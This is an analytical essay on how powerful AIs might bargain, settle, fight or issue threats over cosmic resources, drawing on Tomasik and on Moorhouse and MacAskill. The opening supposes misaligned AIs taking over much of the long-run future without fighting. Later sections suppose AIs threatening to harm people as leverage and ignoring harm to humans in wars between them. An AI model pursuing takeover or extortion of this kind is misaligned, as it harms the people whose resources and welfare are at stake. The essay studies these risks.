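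Wei Dai objected that people may be unable to copy a complex strategy because they do not understand it. An AI that defers to its users' mistaken wishes would then do worse than one free to plan for itself. Christiano replied that the AI would serve what its users would want on reflection, such as gaining resources while leaving them in control. If Dai is right, misaligned AIs could take over much of the long-run future without any fighting.

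### Giving in early

Very powerful AIs might predict who would win a war so well that they rarely fight and instead divide the prize according to the odds. Brian Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, illustrates this with two evenly matched bull seals that want the same 100 cows. They could take 50 each and avoid injury. Tomasik suggests that one reason real seals often fight may be that judging the odds is harder for them than fighting, but capable AIs should be better at judging the odds.

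A very unequal conflict could end even sooner. Suppose A has a 95% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of everything. A can expect 76% of the original total from fighting, and B only 4%. If A offers B 5%, B does better by accepting at once than by fighting. A then gets 95%, and nothing is destroyed.

But B will surrender only if it expects to keep the 5%. If B thinks A will take everything and then delete it, B has nothing to lose by fighting and may cause as much damage as it can in the hope of a better offer.

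Distance makes later bargains harder. Tomasik considers a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light years across that includes our own. Delegates from the edge, travelling as digital signals, would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take as long to get back. Even a trillion years would allow only about 10,000 rounds. Whoever controlled a distant galaxy could also destroy the inspectors sent to check that they were keeping their promises. The Milky Way is only about 100,000 light years across, so bargaining within it would be much faster.

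Tomasik therefore thinks the easiest time to agree is before the first probes leave. The rivals could each take a different part of the universe, or all send probes that carry the same compromise goals. With identical probes, neither side would gain by settling more than its share.

### When every galaxy is worth as much as the last

Rivals are more willing to settle when each extra resource matters less to them than the last. Someone who mainly wants to save the Earth's wildlife, for example, gains little from a billionth galaxy. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of two groups that divide the universe. A group with common-sense ideas of a good future takes the Milky Way, and a group that wants as much happiness as possible takes every other galaxy, so each gets almost everything it wants.

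This doesn't work if both groups value resources linearly, meaning each extra galaxy is worth as much to them as the last. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such preferences may become more common, because very rich people and AIs will already have met the wants that take few resources to satisfy. Their remaining wants may have no limit, such as collecting galaxies or filling them with a particular kind of experience.

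Similar values can even make trade harder. In one of their examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with Bob, because she and Bob want the same resources for incompatible purposes.

Tomasik illustrates the limit on what AIs can gain by settling with an example in which one AI wants to make paperclips and another wants to make staples. If fighting would destroy nothing and the paperclip AI has a two-thirds chance of winning everything, it is indifferent between fighting and taking two-thirds of the resources for certain. The staple AI is likewise indifferent between fighting and taking the remaining third. They can still gain from trade if one needs iron and the other needs energy, or if someone designs a staple that holds a paperclip. Otherwise, the only gain from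 settling is the damage they avoid.

That damage can still be enormous. If two linear AIs with equal chances of winning fought a war that destroyed 5% of everything, they would together lose 5% of the reachable universe for nothing. The table shows which settlements both sides would prefer to that war, depending on how much they value extra resources.

| Payoff from a share of the resources | Smallest share each side would accept | Settlements both prefer to war |
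|---|---|---|
| Square root of the share (diminishing returns) | 24% | 24/76 to 76/24 |
| The share itself (linear) | 47.5% | 47.5/52.5 to 52.5/47.5 |
| Square of the share (increasing returns) | 67% | None |

The narrow range makes AIs with linear payoffs more likely to fight by mistake. If each puts its own chance of winning at 53% instead of 50%, their demands add up to slightly more than 100%. With square-root payoffs, both could think they had a 70% chance and still settle.

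In the last row, half the resources are worth only a quarter as much as all of them, so both sides would prefer to gamble for everything rather than split them. Tomasik gives the example of an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size, though he thinks such agents are rare. Two such agents could still draw lots for everything instead of fighting, if the loser would accept the result.

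### Threats that someone carries out

At worst, the destruction in a war eliminates everything of value, which leaves the future as bad as an empty universe. Carrying out a threat can make the future even worse, because it may involve using resources to create what another side most wants to prevent.

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources. If Bob gives in, the resources transfer to Alice, and the world is worse by his values because he would have used them better. If he refuses and Alice carries out the threat, the animals suffer and the resources she used to do it are lost.

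Suppose Alice and Bob each control 50 units of resources. By Bob's values, each unit he uses does 1 unit of good, and whatever Alice normally does with hers is worth nothing, so the total is 50. If Alice uses 2 of her units to carry out threats, and each does 30 units of harm by Bob's values, the total falls to 50 − 60 = −10. The harm done with 2% of the resources then outweighs all the good done with the other 98%.

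The long-run cost depends on how much bad a unit of resources can produce compared with how much good. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that if a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats, the future would be far from its best on most of the moral views they consider. The exceptions are views that limit how good the future can be and let goods make up for bads without giving bads much extra weight. But some views count goods and bads separately, with a limit on each. The future could then reach both limits and be worth nothing overall, or less than nothing if the limit on bads is further from zero.

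Threats can also transfer a great deal of resources without anyone carrying them out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of what they have to extortion. The harm would then come from how the extortionists used what they took.

Moorhouse and MacAskill admit they have not studied threats in depth, and few people write publicly about threats for fear of encouraging them. They think it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires some sacrifice, but doubt every side would accept a legal system that banned them. The surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements proposed for AI agents could make some of these threats harmless, if both sides adopted them in time.

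### What should an outsider care about?

An outsider may care more about which of two warring AIs, A or B, wins than about how much they destroy. Suppose the outcome is worth 1 to the outsider if A uses all the resources and 0 if B does. An equal split is worth 0.5. A war at even odds that destroys 5% of the resources is worth 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, which is 0.025 less than the split. Raising A's chance of winning that war from 50% to 60% adds 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, almost four times that difference.

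| Share destroyed by the war | Cost to the outsider compared with an equal split | Gain from raising A's chance from 50% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.025 | 0.095 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.05 |

A pure transfer between A and B can therefore be a large gain or loss for everyone else. Once the war destroys more than about 17% of the resources, that waste matters more than a change of ten percentage points in A's chance of winning.

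The destruction also matters more if B's goals have some value. If B's use of the resources were worth 0.8, the outsider would lose 0.045 from the 5% war and gain only 0.019 from a ten-point increase in A's chance of winning. Someone who believes B's goals are worthless could easily be wrong, especially if B's supporters say the same of A.

The calculation doesn't give the outsider a reason to prefer war. If A's chance of winning is 60%, a settlement that reflects the two sides' relative strength gives A 60% of the resources and is worth 0.6 to the outsider, while the war is worth 0.57. A settlement that gave A less than 57% would be worse for the outsider than war, but A would also reject it if it valued resources linearly. The case for strengthening A is also weaker if many outsiders act on it. If both sides' supporters spend heavily to improve their side's odds, much of that spending will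 cancel out and add to the loss.

The outsider's own values may also have diminishing returns. Suppose A needs only 1% of the resources to achieve everything the outsider cares about. An equal split is then worth the full 1, but a war at even odds is worth only 0.5, even if it destroys nothing. For such an outsider, the main danger is that A ends up with nothing, so a settlement that guarantees A a small share is worth more than a better chance of total victory. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly point out that a small fraction of all resources could be enough for a near-best future, according to views that are easy to satisfy.

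### Wars between AIs whose goals mean nothing to us

If neither A's nor B's use of resources is worth anything to people, then by the same calculation the loss from a war between them is zero, however much it destroys. A commenter on *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, a post about the risk that AI will cause suffering on a vast scale, does not care about wars between misaligned AIs, even frequent ones, because their goals would have nothing to do with human values. The same would apply to threats between them. If paperclips don't matter to us, it doesn't matter if one AI destroys another's paperclips to punish it.

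This is right about the prize itself, but it leaves out harm to third parties. Suppose people still hold 1% of the resources when the two AIs go to war. If the fighting destroys half of that 1%, people lose half of everything they have, and neither AI has any reason to take that loss into account. An AI might also attack people if they supply its opponent with labour or computing power.

Threats become much more dangerous for people if one of the AIs cares about them. A threat works only if it concerns something its target values, so even a rival otherwise indifferent to people would have a reason to threaten to harm them. Another participant in the same discussion worries mainly about wars in which at least one powerful AI is roughly as well aligned as GPT-4 seemed to be. The commenter who dismissed wars between misaligned AIs accepts the related danger that a partly aligned AI might keep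 people alive without caring whether they suffer.

The AIs' own computations might matter too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* suggests that advanced AIs could run huge numbers of subroutines similar enough to the pain processes in our brains to suffer. A war might lead the AIs to run more of these subroutines, for example if they made weapons or soldiers more effective. But if the AIs would also have run them in peacetime, a war that destroyed their computers could reduce total suffering. Whether such a war is a loss then depends on how the AIs would otherwise have used the resources.
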